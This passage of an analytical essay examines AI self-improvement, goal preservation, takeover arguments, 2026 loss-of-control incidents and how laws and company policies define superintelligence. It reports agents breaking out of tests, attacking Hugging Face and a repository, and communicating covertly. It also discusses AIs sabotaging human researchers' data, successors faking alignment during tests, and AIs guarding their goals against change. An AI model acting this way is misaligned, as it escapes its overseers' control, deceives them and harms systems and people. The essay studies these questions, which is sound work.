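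Let p be the chance that the successor is faithful. Building it is worth 100 × p on average, which is more than 10 whenever p is above 10%. An AI that gave its successor only a 20% chance of being faithful would therefore still do better, on average, by building it.

Now suppose that the goal is limited and can never be worth more than 12. For example, the AI might have to organise one conference, which it can already do quite well. Building the successor is now worth 12 × p, which is more than 10 only if p is above 83%. The AI would be taking the same risk as before for a much smaller gain.

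Omohundro and Salib could therefore both be right, but about different machines. An AI with an almost unlimited goal would risk creating a successor that it had good reason to distrust, while an AI with a modest goal would first want to be fairly sure that it could trust the successor.

The result also depends on how bad an unfaithful successor would be. In general, the chance of faithfulness has to be higher than:

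(value of staying − value if unfaithful) / (value if faithful − value if unfaithful)

If an unfaithful successor would still achieve 8 of the original 10 units, perhaps because its goal was only slightly different, the AI with the unlimited goal needs only about a 2% chance that its successor will be faithful. If an unfaithful successor would do harm worth −50 units, the AI needs a 40% chance. Salib's metal-bending AI is closer to the second case, because it might have to fight its successor for metal.

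The risk of losing the original goal accumulates over repeated rounds of self-improvement. If each new version has a 95% chance of keeping the previous version's goal, the chance that the goal survives ten versions is about 60%. After 45 versions, it is just under 10%. An AI that had to commit at the start to a fixed number of rounds, with the same payoffs at the end, would accept up to 44 rounds if its goal were unlimited, but at most three if its goal were limited.

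The calculation assumes that the AI cares only about the average result. Some agents might prefer a guaranteed 10 to a gamble, as many people would. Such agents would more often hold back from improving themselves, even with an unlimited goal.

### Safer ways to improve

Building a very different successor is the riskiest way for an AI to improve itself. An AI could start with a safer method, and several replies to Salib rely on this possibility.

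*It could copy itself.* An exact copy has the same weights and so the same learned goals. Salib objects that large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways that none of their members intended, and that copies with self-referring goals would compete. But the AI could limit the danger by giving each copy a short task, forbidding it to make further copies, and deleting it afterwards. A copy that values paperclips in general would have no reason to object, though one that values only its own paperclips might.

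The Hugging Face incident is some evidence about how such groups behave. METR's investigation found that some agents sacrificed their own working environments to pass information to others, which would be surprising if each agent cared only about its own score. However, all of them faced the same faulty test, and an agent that helped the group there might still compete with it for a prize that only one could win.

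*It could run on faster hardware.* The weights would stay the same, and Salib accepts that this is a relatively low-risk improvement, but he doubts that it would get far, for two reasons. The AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice. A mind that runs thousands of times faster might also develop different priorities, because everything around it would seem to happen so slowly.

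The first reason is weak, because an AI with money and an internet connection could rent computers instead of manufacturing them. Salib says later in the paper that an AI capable of improving itself might be able to get extra hardware through the internet. The second reason is possible but speculative, since moderate increases in speed are unlikely to change what a system values.

*It could add tools.* Better search software, a larger store of notes or a narrow program for designing circuits would make an AI more capable without changing its weights. The Hugging Face agents did something like this when they improved their internet access in case it helped the group later. That is probably the best example so far of the second premise in a real system, although better access did not improve how well the agents could think.

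Safe improvements could also make riskier ones safer. An AI that had doubled its speed and improved its tools would be better at studying its own weights, and could use what it learned to check the next change. Such improvements can be worth making even if, as Salib might reply, they are too small to lead to superintelligence. In the illustration, an upgrade that raises the result only from 10 to 15 is worth making if the chance of keeping the goal is above 67%, and for a faster chip that chance should be far higher.

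### Whether an AI could align a successor more easily than people can

People who try to align an AI have to explain what they want, but they disagree about it and change their minds. An AI that modifies itself has some advantages over them. It can make a copy of itself, retrain the copy slightly, and compare the two on a million decisions, keeping the original as a backup in case anything goes wrong. It can treat its own choices as the standard, so it doesn't have to put its goal into words.

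The comparison works only for situations the AI can test. Salib's AIs that bend and cast metal would have looked identical in any test that didn't offer a choice between the two methods. A successor that was cleverer than its maker might also notice the test and behave as its maker hoped until the test ended. The backup helps only if the original stays in control of the switch, and a more capable successor might prevent that.

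So an AI could probably align a slightly improved version of itself more easily than people can align an AI. This advantage shrinks as the improvement gets larger, and if the AI takes many small steps instead, the risk from each step accumulates.

Whether an AI would want to improve itself also depends on how its goal is stored. Bostrom thought that an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would be easier to create than one with human values. If a future AI had such a goal written explicitly in its code, it could pass the goal to an improved version of itself by copying a few lines. Salib's argument applies to AIs whose goals are learned and hidden in their weights. These include present language models, if they have lasting goals at all.

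### Competition

If rival AIs are improving themselves, an AI that stays the same could lose its resources to one of them. In the illustration, suppose this competition cuts the value of staying the same from 10 to 2. An AI with the unlimited goal should now build a successor if the chance that the successor will be faithful is above 2%. For an AI with the limited goal, the threshold is 17%.

An AI's developers can also be its rivals, because they tend to stop running an old model when they release a better one. An AI that expects this gains little by refusing to improve itself, since a better model will replace it anyway.

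Salib thinks AIs might be able to hold back together from improving themselves, even though people seem to be failing to hold back. There may be only a few AIs capable of improving themselves, which would make agreement easier. They might show one another their code to prove that they mean to keep a promise, and exact copies could predict each other's decisions. Holding back may also be easier than it looks. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side gains by breaking the agreement whatever the other does. Salib suggests that AI development may be more like a *stag hunt*, in which each side is content to cooperate as long as it expects the others to.

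He adds that the AIs might try to stop people from improving AI as well, by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code.

However, these promises are hard to check for the same reason that a successor is risky. An AI that can't read its own goals in its weights well enough to copy them can't show them to a rival either. Salib concedes in a note that understanding the relevant code may be a hard problem.

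An agreement among cautious AIs not to improve themselves would leave out the incautious ones. If 99 AIs refuse because they value their present goals, the hundredth may go ahead because it doesn't care whether its goals survive. It would soon be more capable than the others. The most capable AIs might then be those that had cared least about keeping their goals.

An AI's refusal matters only if people respect it, since developers can retrain a model without its agreement or give the work to another model. According to Anthropic, Claude already leads part of the company's AI research. Perhaps Claude has no lasting goal that a successor would threaten, or perhaps training has made it willing to do this work anyway. Either way, it is helping to build better models because people gave it the job, so the argument about what an AI would want doesn't apply.

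## How the three distinctions change arguments about catastrophe

Whatever an AI would choose for itself, many people fear that one could take control of the world from humanity. The usual argument runs from a self-improving machine to a disaster, and its steps depend on different properties. Barrett and Baum break it into five:

| Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. People build a seed AI | Self-improvement. A specialist in AI research might do, so breadth is optional |
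| 2. It improves itself again and again | Recursive self-improvement, and something to keep it going (the AI's own goal, or a program that restarts it) |
| 3. The result is a superintelligence | Generality, because a superintelligence exceeds people in virtually every domain |
| 4. It becomes powerful enough to dominate the world | Generality, access to the world, and a goal that power would serve |
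| 5. It uses that power to cause a catastrophe | A goal that conflicts with human survival or welfare |

Self-improvement matters only in the first three steps, where it explains how the machine became so capable. If a company built an equally capable machine by ordinary research, steps 4 and 5 would be just as worrying. A proof that self-improvement always stalls would therefore rule out only one route to superintelligence.

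Goals matter mostly toward the end of the argument. An AI could complete the first three steps without having a goal, if people or a simple program kept the process running. Getting from there to a takeover requires a goal, which could be the machine's or its owner's.

Step 5 also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume in their model that losing control to a superintelligence isn't catastrophic in itself, but they acknowledge that people could contest this. Anyone who does can end the argument at step 4, because they would count the loss of control as a catastrophe even if the superintelligence ran the world kindly and well.

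### Six conditions that must hold together

Barrett and Baum turned these steps into a *fault tree*, a diagram engineers use to work out how a system such as a nuclear power plant could fail. The disaster goes at the top, with the events that could cause it branching below. An AND gate means that all the events beneath it have to happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For example, a house burns down if a fire starts AND nobody puts it out, and the fire can start in the kitchen OR in the fuse box.

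In their tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions, all joined by AND. Three of them concern whether a superintelligence gains the power to do harm:

- A takeoff from seed AI to superintelligence is possible.
- People build a seed AI.
- Containment fails, so nothing stops the AI from taking off and gaining a decisive advantage.

The other three concern whether it would use that power harmfully:

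- People try to make its goals safe and fail, or don't try.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe. (Some writers expect very intelligent minds to become cooperative by themselves.)
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The conditions don't divide perfectly into capability and goals. Containment depends on the people who design it as well as on the AI's skill at escaping. Deterrence can stop an AI from acting on a goal, but it doesn't change the goal. Bostrom also thinks that nobody could deter an AI that already had a decisive advantage. If he is right, the last condition adds nothing.

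This affects anyone who wants to put numbers on the tree, which Barrett and Baum did not do. If each of the six conditions had a 50% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance of catastrophe would be about 1.6%. At 90% each, it would be 53%. If deterrence is hopeless once the other five conditions hold, the chance that it fails should be 100% instead of 50%, which doubles the 1.6% to about 3.1%. People who guess the six numbers separately and multiply them can easily underestimate the chance of catastrophe, because they forget that the same cleverness might defeat several safeguards at once.

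The uncertainty is bigger on the goals side. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that designers could build into a seed AI: giving it safe goals, keeping its goals stable while it improves, leaving it open to correction during takeoff, and anything else that might help. They didn't know whether designers would need only one of these to work or all four, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose each measure has an even chance of failing, independently of the rest. The chance of ending up with unsafe goals is then about 6% if one success is enough, and about 94% if all four have to work.

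The best time to build a seed AI is also unclear. An early one would run on slower hardware, which makes a gradual takeoff more likely, and people might be able to correct the AI along the way. But its designers would have had less time to work out what goals to give it. Some researchers want a mathematical proof that the AI's goals are stable before anyone switches it on. Others would rather shape its goals with reward and punishment as it develops, which only works if it develops slowly.

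The tree's largest gap comes from starting with a seed AI. If nobody builds one, the tree shows no catastrophe at all, however capable and badly directed other AI systems may be. It therefore leaves out:

- people who use a capable AI to attack other people;
- a superintelligence that human researchers build without any self-improving machine;
- a large number of fairly capable agents that gain control together;
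- a slow loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another.

Barrett and Baum acknowledge that other AI scenarios could cause great harm, and say they chose this one because it had attracted so much attention. Their tree could cover more cases if one condition, that an AI somehow becomes capable enough to take control, replaced those about takeoff and seed AI. The conditions about goals would stay the same. But limits on self-improvement, which count as containment in the original tree, would not protect against an AI that became this capable without improving itself.

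### Eight kinds of system

A system can be general or narrow, goal-directed or not, and self-improving or not, which makes eight combinations. The table below includes four dangers. In *misuse*, a person uses the system to do harm. In an *accident*, the system fails or follows a badly written instruction. In *loss of control*, it acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they can't readily stop it. In a *rapid takeoff*, it improves faster than people can respond.

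| Breadth | Goal-directed | Self-improving | Example | Dangers that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | No | No | A face-recognition program | Misuse, accident |
| Narrow | No | Yes | A compiler that speeds up its own code | Misuse, accident |
| Narrow | Yes | No | An agent that plays a boat-racing game | Misuse, accident |
| Narrow | Yes | Yes | A specialist in AI research that wants better versions of itself (imagined) | All four, if its skill spreads to other subjects |
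| General | No | No | An "oracle" that only answers questions (imagined) | Misuse, accident |
| General | No | Yes | A collection of AI services that improve one another (imagined) | Misuse, accident, rapid takeoff |
| General | Yes | No | A 2026 language-model agent that works for days | Misuse, accident, loss of control |
| General | Yes | Yes | A superintelligence that wants only paperclips (imagined) | All four |

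All three properties come in degrees, so some of these labels apply only loosely. The 2026 agent, for example, is general only in the sense that it can do many kinds of task.

Misuse and accident appear in every row because people can abuse any tool and any tool can fail. The rows differ in how bad the result can be. The boat-racing agent comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The agent learned to circle one area forever, hitting the same targets for points, instead of heading for the finishing line. This is funny in a game, but a share-trading program with the same fault could empty a pension fund.

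People disagree most about four of the combinations.

Some writers see an agent that is general and goal-directed but not self-improving mainly as a step towards the self-improving machine they consider dangerous. Others think it is dangerous enough already, because software is easy to copy. Ten thousand copies that never sleep would work as many hours a week as 42,000 full-time employees. They could earn money, write software and look for weak passwords without any of them becoming cleverer. Whether that would be enough for a takeover depends on whether large numbers can make up for a lack of exceptional ability. They can in most large organisations, but 42,000 average chess players would still lose to a grandmaster.

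*Narrow, goal-directed and self-improving.* People disagree about how much an AI that specialized in AI research could improve itself without broader knowledge. If it improved a lot, it might not stay narrow, which would move it to the bottom row of the table. A classification made only once, before the system was switched on, would then be wrong.

*General, without goals or self-improvement.* The dispute is about how long an oracle would remain one. Like the Scientist AI, an oracle could become part of an agent as soon as a user added a scaffold.

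*General and self-improving, without goals of its own.* If a company's models built better models when told to, progress might become very fast even though none of the models had goals of its own. The main danger would then come from whoever owned the resulting models, or from a mistake that spread through several generations of them before anyone noticed.

The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that any such takeoff is coming. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether it is possible, and that AI companies avoid the problem by claiming that their models will solve it. He calls this claim a trope that futurists have been selling since the 1960s. He is right that "the AI will figure it out" is not a method, but the age of the idea is not evidence against it.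 Since 2025, researchers have built small systems that get better at improving themselves, at least for a while, though how far this can go is still an open question.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark. The argument fails because "light" changes its meaning halfway through, as any crow could confirm. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, claim that the standard argument for human extinction by AI has the same fault. They state it as follows:

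1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (This is the orthogonality thesis.)
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk, meaning a risk to the survival of humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it is *general* intelligence, like a human being's but greater. In the second it is *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. They then try to use one meaning throughout:

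- *General intelligence in both premises.* A machine that was far better than people at every kind of thinking should also be better at questioning its goals, as the stamp collector did, so it might not keep just any goal.
- *Instrumental intelligence in both premises.* A chess program finds excellent moves but knows nothing beyond its 64 squares. To threaten anyone, it would have to realise that it runs on electricity and that people control the switch. Müller and Cannon describe this as moving to a wider frame. An adult does it when she notices that the point of playing chess with a small child is to have fun, and lets the child win.

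Müller and Cannon then ask why the widening should stop at the point on which the argument depends. They imagine AlphaGo+++, a hugely improved Go program. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not that killing all humans has "negative utility". Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that could reach the first thought would never reach the second.

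The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that the program could consider either thought, but argues that it would accept only thoughts it judged to be true, and that a more intelligent machine accepts fewer falsehoods. If the program's only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. Killing everybody wouldn't reduce its wins, so by that measure the claim that killing everybody has negative utility is false.

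Häggström also expects an AI to keep its final goal, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill, but he describes an exception. A stronger AI captures an AI whose only goal is more paperclips, reads its code and offers it a deal. If the paperclip AI changes its goal to protecting ecosystems, the captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. The paperclip AI calculates that accepting will lead to more paperclips, so it changes its goal.

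Such cases led Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, to separate a strong version of the thesis from a weak one. In the strong version, more or less any goal can go with any level of intelligence in any environment. In the weak version, each pair need only be possible in some environment. A highly intelligent AI could then have the goal of making paperclips, but perhaps not keep it for long near that stronger AI.

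The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the AI couldn't recognise that ecosystems are a better goal than paperclips. Häggström answered that an AI that did so would never have had paperclips as its real goal. He later admitted that this is a little circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a fixed final goal. The assumption would fail if there were objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and if knowing them compelled it to act on them. Häggström is sceptical of this combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", but can't rule it out.

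Even the Tall Order might not save anyone. If the true morality were to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence might decide that human brains are an inefficient way to produce it and replace them with something better. But suppose that the Tall Order has a 30% chance of being true and would prevent catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is otherwise 20%. The overall risk is then 14%. (These numbers are invented; Häggström's own estimate of existential risk from AI over the next hundred years is somewhere near 10%.)

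Häggström has the stronger argument about means and ends. Müller and Cannon use "general" to mean both competence in many subjects and good judgement about what to want, but the takeover argument depends only on the first. They quote Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of instrumental intelligence, but it requires success in a wide range of environments, which AlphaGo would not achieve. The definition is therefore both broad and instrumental.

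However, his reply works best for machines with one settled goal. He says himself that people often don't know what their final goals are, and try out different ones until one suits them. A language model whose aims are a jumble of trained habits may be more like a person, in which case reflection could change its goals, for better or worse.

The practical disagreement is smaller than it looks. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do enormous and perhaps catastrophic damage if people design or use it badly, but they reject the argument that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe.

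People who warn about AI also shift between different claims. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses them of a "switcheroo" in which they defend the claim that an intelligent machine *could* have almost any goal, then argue as if they had shown that a hostile goal is likely. The orthogonality thesis supports only the first claim.

In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, the entrepreneur and Stanford lecturer Jerry Kaplan called existential risk from AI "made-up", blamed science fiction for it and likened it to aliens landing tomorrow. But films can exaggerate a danger or happen to be right about it, so the source of a fear doesn't settle how likely the event is. The comparison with aliens is also weak, because companies are spending billions of dollars on developing AI and none are spending such sums on attracting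 aliens. Mounk also mentions that Kaplan thinks something like AGI may already exist. Kaplan's two views are compatible if AGI only means a system with broad abilities, but they seem contradictory to someone who thinks an AGI must have goals and improve itself.

### Narrow, without desires, or general

Three common inferences go straight from one property to a verdict about danger.

Being narrow makes a program safer, since one that knows only chess can't plan a takeover, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because people can combine narrow abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attacker who wants to trick an employee into giving away a password. The tasks are scanning social media, picking out people who have revealed personal details, and writing a persuasive email. None of these is malicious in itself, and a marketing department does all three. The harm comes from how the attacker combines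 them, which no single program has information about.

Narrow systems can also do harm because they are so widely used. The software that picks what people see on social media has a narrow job, and critics blame it for many social problems. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that research on these harms is still inconclusive, and that the uncertainty is part of the problem. Nobody can trace a change in public mood to its source the way investigators can usually trace a car crash to a faulty part.

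The argument that an AI is safe because it has no desires depends on what "desire" means. If a desire is a feeling, the argument fails, because a homing missile has no feelings and is still dangerous. If a desire is any goal that guides behaviour, the argument is more reasonable, because a system without one can't turn against its owner. But its owner can still use it to do harm. For example, an oracle that answers every question truthfully would be as helpful to a poisoner as to a doctor.

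*AGI is not a milestone*, another 2025 essay, by Narayanan and Kapoor, offers a counterexample to the argument that an AI will take off because it is general. They imagine a much better version of o3, an OpenAI model that could search the web and use tools. This version can find any page it needs and run any code, and it is superhuman at chess because it downloads a chess engine. By some definitions it is an AGI, yet it can't learn a new skill from experience unless somebody retrains it. They conclude that we could have AGI while recursive self-improvement is still far off, "or vice versa".

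They also expect obstacles to slow any AI that does AI research, including the cost of computing, the need for real-world data, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers. An AI that wrote thousands of papers a day could make this worse, but an AI could also read everything, which human researchers don't have time to do. The study is a reason to doubt that more research always means faster progress, but it doesn't show what would happen if AIs did the research.

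### Where each side puts the threshold

Yudkowsky and Bostrom see the start of rapid self-improvement as the most important moment. A machine could go from unimpressive to unstoppable before anyone had time to react, so people would have to get its goals right beforehand. Its past performance would be a poor guide to its behavior even a month later.

Others expect the danger to come from capable agents, whether or not those agents improve themselves. Bengio and colleagues, for example, propose a Scientist AI that understands as much of the world as possible but has no agency, a design that makes sense only if agency is the source of the danger.

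Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either generality or superintelligence is a threshold worth watching. They distinguish *capability*, what a system can do, from *power*, its ability to change its surroundings. A brilliant accountant without the password to the company's bank account is capable but has no power over the money in it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become more capable indefinitely, but they think people can limit its power by restricting its access, monitoring it, testing it before and after release, and building in switches that stop it automatically. They see AI as a "normal technology", like electricity, whose effects arrive over decades as people learn to use it.

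They class catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero but research could find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled the question.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the *AI 2027* forecasters at the AI Futures Project, disputes six of this view's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control is enough without alignment, and that people can set speculative risks aside. The last objection is a good one, because a speculative risk may turn out to be large. Astronomers, for example, keep tracking an asteroid that has a 2% chance of hitting Earth.

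| View | Threshold that matters most | Main safeguard | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Bostrom | The start of rapid self-improvement | Safe goals before takeoff | Self-improvement that keeps fading out |
| Bengio and colleagues | Capable AI that acts by itself | AI that explains without acting | Very capable agents that reliably stay within their limits |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No level of capability; what matters is the power people give AI | Limited access, monitoring and testing | Agents that keep gaining power nobody gave them |

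Narayanan and Kapoor make one exception, for self-improvement. *AGI is not a milestone* recommends early warning systems for it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the normal-technology view holds "unless and until" there is some break such as recursive self-improvement. So the best-known critics of AGI as a threshold still allow for something close to seed AI, though they don't think it has arrived. *At a glance*, a list of their writing, includes an August 2026 essay called *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The essay is based on two case studies, which are thin evidence about how long this limit will last.

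### What the incidents of 2026 show

None of the agents in the incidents of 2026 had to rewrite itself to cause trouble. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Narayanan and Kapoor's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate although they weren't supposed to, and others that attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. *Is This the Singularity?* (2026) adds the hacking of an Australian government website, and cites a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had taken questionable steps.

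These cases show that people can lose control of an AI, at least for a time, even if it isn't a seed AI. Broad skill, a task and a weakness in the AI's containment were enough. Barrett and Baum's fault tree leaves out such cases because it begins with a machine that improves itself.

The incidents also count against a simple reading of *AI as Normal Technology*, in which AI has only the power people choose to give it, because the agents gained power over Hugging Face that nobody had chosen to give them. The essay also argues that an AI which takes instructions too literally would fail early tests, long before anyone trusted it with something important. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would soon be taken back for repair. In July the tests did reveal the bad behaviour, but they also caused the damage, because an agent that can break out of a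 test can do harm while it is being tested.

People who work on AI safety mostly saw the incidents as a failure of alignment, while security experts mostly saw a failure to take basic precautions. Both can be right, because the fault tree joins "containment fails" and "attempts to make goals safe fail" with AND. The agents pursued goals they shouldn't have, and nothing stopped them. Either safe goals or working containment would have prevented the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view. They think known security methods would have stopped the Hugging Face attack, but that the problem of controlling more capable agents is still unsolved, and they say the new evidence has changed their views on AI safety.

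The incidents are much weaker evidence of a coming takeoff. *Is This the Singularity?* suggests that AI may be close to improving itself without supervision, and says it is no coincidence that the safety incidents are happening at the same time. The two could well have a common cause, since an agent that is good at programming can both write training software and break into a server. But the break-ins would have looked the same if recursive self-improvement were impossible. Breaking into a company's servers is also far short of dominating the world, which is the fourth step of the takeover argument.

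Many safety researchers expect such incidents to get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up if companies invest in it. To find out who is right, we would need to know how often capable agents escape from well-built confinement. We can't learn this from the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's precautions were inadequate.

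## How laws and company policies draw the lines

How carefully a company has to confine an agent depends partly on which rules apply to it, and every rule starts by defining the systems it covers. Lawmakers and AI companies use very different definitions. Some are based on how many kinds of task a system can do, and others only on how much computation was used to train it. Self-modification appears in few of them.

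### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, starts with a very wide category, the *AI system*. The definition seems to cover autonomy, self-modification and goals, but it requires very little of each:

- *Autonomy.* The system operates with "varying levels of autonomy", which only means that it has some independence from people.
- *Adaptiveness.* It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so it may go on learning while people use it. Because of the word "may", a frozen system counts too.
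- *Objectives.* It works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, for "explicit or implicit objectives". A spam filter has the implicit objective of sorting mail, so a system doesn't need a represented goal or a lasting one.

A simple thermostat isn't an AI system under the Act, although it brings a room to a set temperature. It follows a rule that a person wrote, without inferring anything.

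A *general-purpose AI model* shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can become part of many other products. This definition depends only on generality. Because "wide range" is vague, the European Commission added a rule of thumb in 2025. A model probably counts if training it took more than 10^23 operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. But a model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to count, even above that figure.

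Companies have extra duties if their general-purpose model poses a *systemic risk*, such as testing it for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. A model belongs to this group if its capabilities match those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that they do if training the model took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also add a model below this threshold, and may consider how many businesses in the EU use it, how well it learns new tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it has.

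The Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models as a source of systemic risk, but these abilities matter only if the model already counts as general-purpose.

Self-modification matters more in the rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications. A company normally needs a new assessment if it substantially changes a high-risk system after release. If the system keeps learning, changes that the company planned and documented beforehand don't count as substantial. This rule works for a system that adjusts itself within known limits, but it suits a recursive self-improver badly because each version designs the changes for the next, so nobody can document them all beforehand.

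### Two American bills on superintelligence

In September 2025, the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which has the most complete definition of all. It calls an AI "artificial superintelligence" if it has, or someone could easily modify it to have, all three of these characteristics:

1. It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, "in pursuit of broad objectives".
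2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It could "potentially exhibit the capacity to independently modify or enhance its own functions" in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

The three clauses correspond to goals, generality and self-modification, but their thresholds are odd. The second requires only that the machine match people, a level most writers would call AGI. The third reads "modify *or* enhance", so a system that made itself worse could satisfy it if the change helped it escape oversight. "Potentially" and "plausibly" weaken the clause further. An agent that can edit the file containing its own instructions might qualify, though it is far from being a seed AI.

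The definition also has little direct effect, because the bill's duties depend on a different term. An "advanced artificial intelligence system" is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Its developer would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Breaking these rules would cost at least $1 million a day. Under the programme, officials would estimate whether the tested systems could reach superintelligence and draw up options for Congress, possibly including nationalization.

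The tests would also look for a "loss-of-control scenario", where the bill covers goals much more broadly. It is enough for a system to pursue goals its designers didn't intend or to behave "contrary to its instruction". Read literally, the second condition includes a chatbot that answers in French when asked for English.

A third senator, Marsha Blackburn, joined as a cosponsor in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). The bill was still in committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

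Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of a bill, proposes to outlaw superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for offenders. Under their definition, a system is superintelligent if it passes either of two tests:

- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks".
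- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

Neither test mentions self-modification. The second is about ability, so a system could pass it without wanting to take over. The change from "all" to "either" means that a passive system that answered questions on a broad range of subjects as well as people do would be illegal under this bill but wouldn't be superintelligent under Hawley and Blumenthal's.

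The first test doesn't specify which humans the machine has to match. Some models now on sale may already count as illegal superintelligences if the standard is the median adult, but the ban might not apply for years if it is the best expert in each subject. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raises a similar problem, since regulators would have to decide when improvements across enough abilities had become unacceptable. Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January.

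### Compute and revenue in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, now in force, covers only general-purpose models, which developers train on broad data and design for a wide range of tasks. The law classifies such a model as a "frontier model" if its training, including later fine-tuning, takes more than 10^26 operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

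A threshold based on the number of operations used in training is practical because a developer knows the number before training begins, and nobody has to agree on what intelligence is. The number is also a reasonable guide to cost, so the threshold exempts students and small firms.

But counting training compute misses some kinds of improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine became a much better programmer by rewriting only its scaffold, so its training compute didn't increase. Under a legal limit on training compute, its first and last agents would count as equally powerful.

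California's law does cover a model's behaviour once the model meets the law's threshold. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also address the risk that a model they use internally gets around oversight. This matters for self-improvement, which would probably begin inside a company long before the public saw the result.

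### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of control that the companies promised: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members. None of these controls depends on a definition of super intelligence. They are supposed to stop models from gaining unintended access to other computers, so they apply to the behaviour of existing agents. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that the accord was still voluntary in December.

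Trump signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the new term for now means the same as the old one does in federal law. That law defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives", so the new term also covers narrow systems such as spam filters.

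"Human-defined" is narrower than the European "explicit or implicit". If a model picks up an aim in training that nobody intended, no human defined that aim. A lawyer could answer that people defined it by writing the training formula, but the wording fits a route planner better than it fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The order also gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new definition. Only Congress can change the definition in the statute, and Arnold & Porter point out that making it broader or narrower could change the scope of every law that relies on it.

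### What the companies measure

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all written policies that name AI research as a danger in itself. Their thresholds are more specific than anything in the laws:

| Policy | Threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), "High" | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
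| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), "Critical" | The model can fully automate AI research. Signs of this are a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation of model in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025), acceleration | People have used the model to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
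| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025), automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost |
| Anthropic's policy (2026) | AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress |

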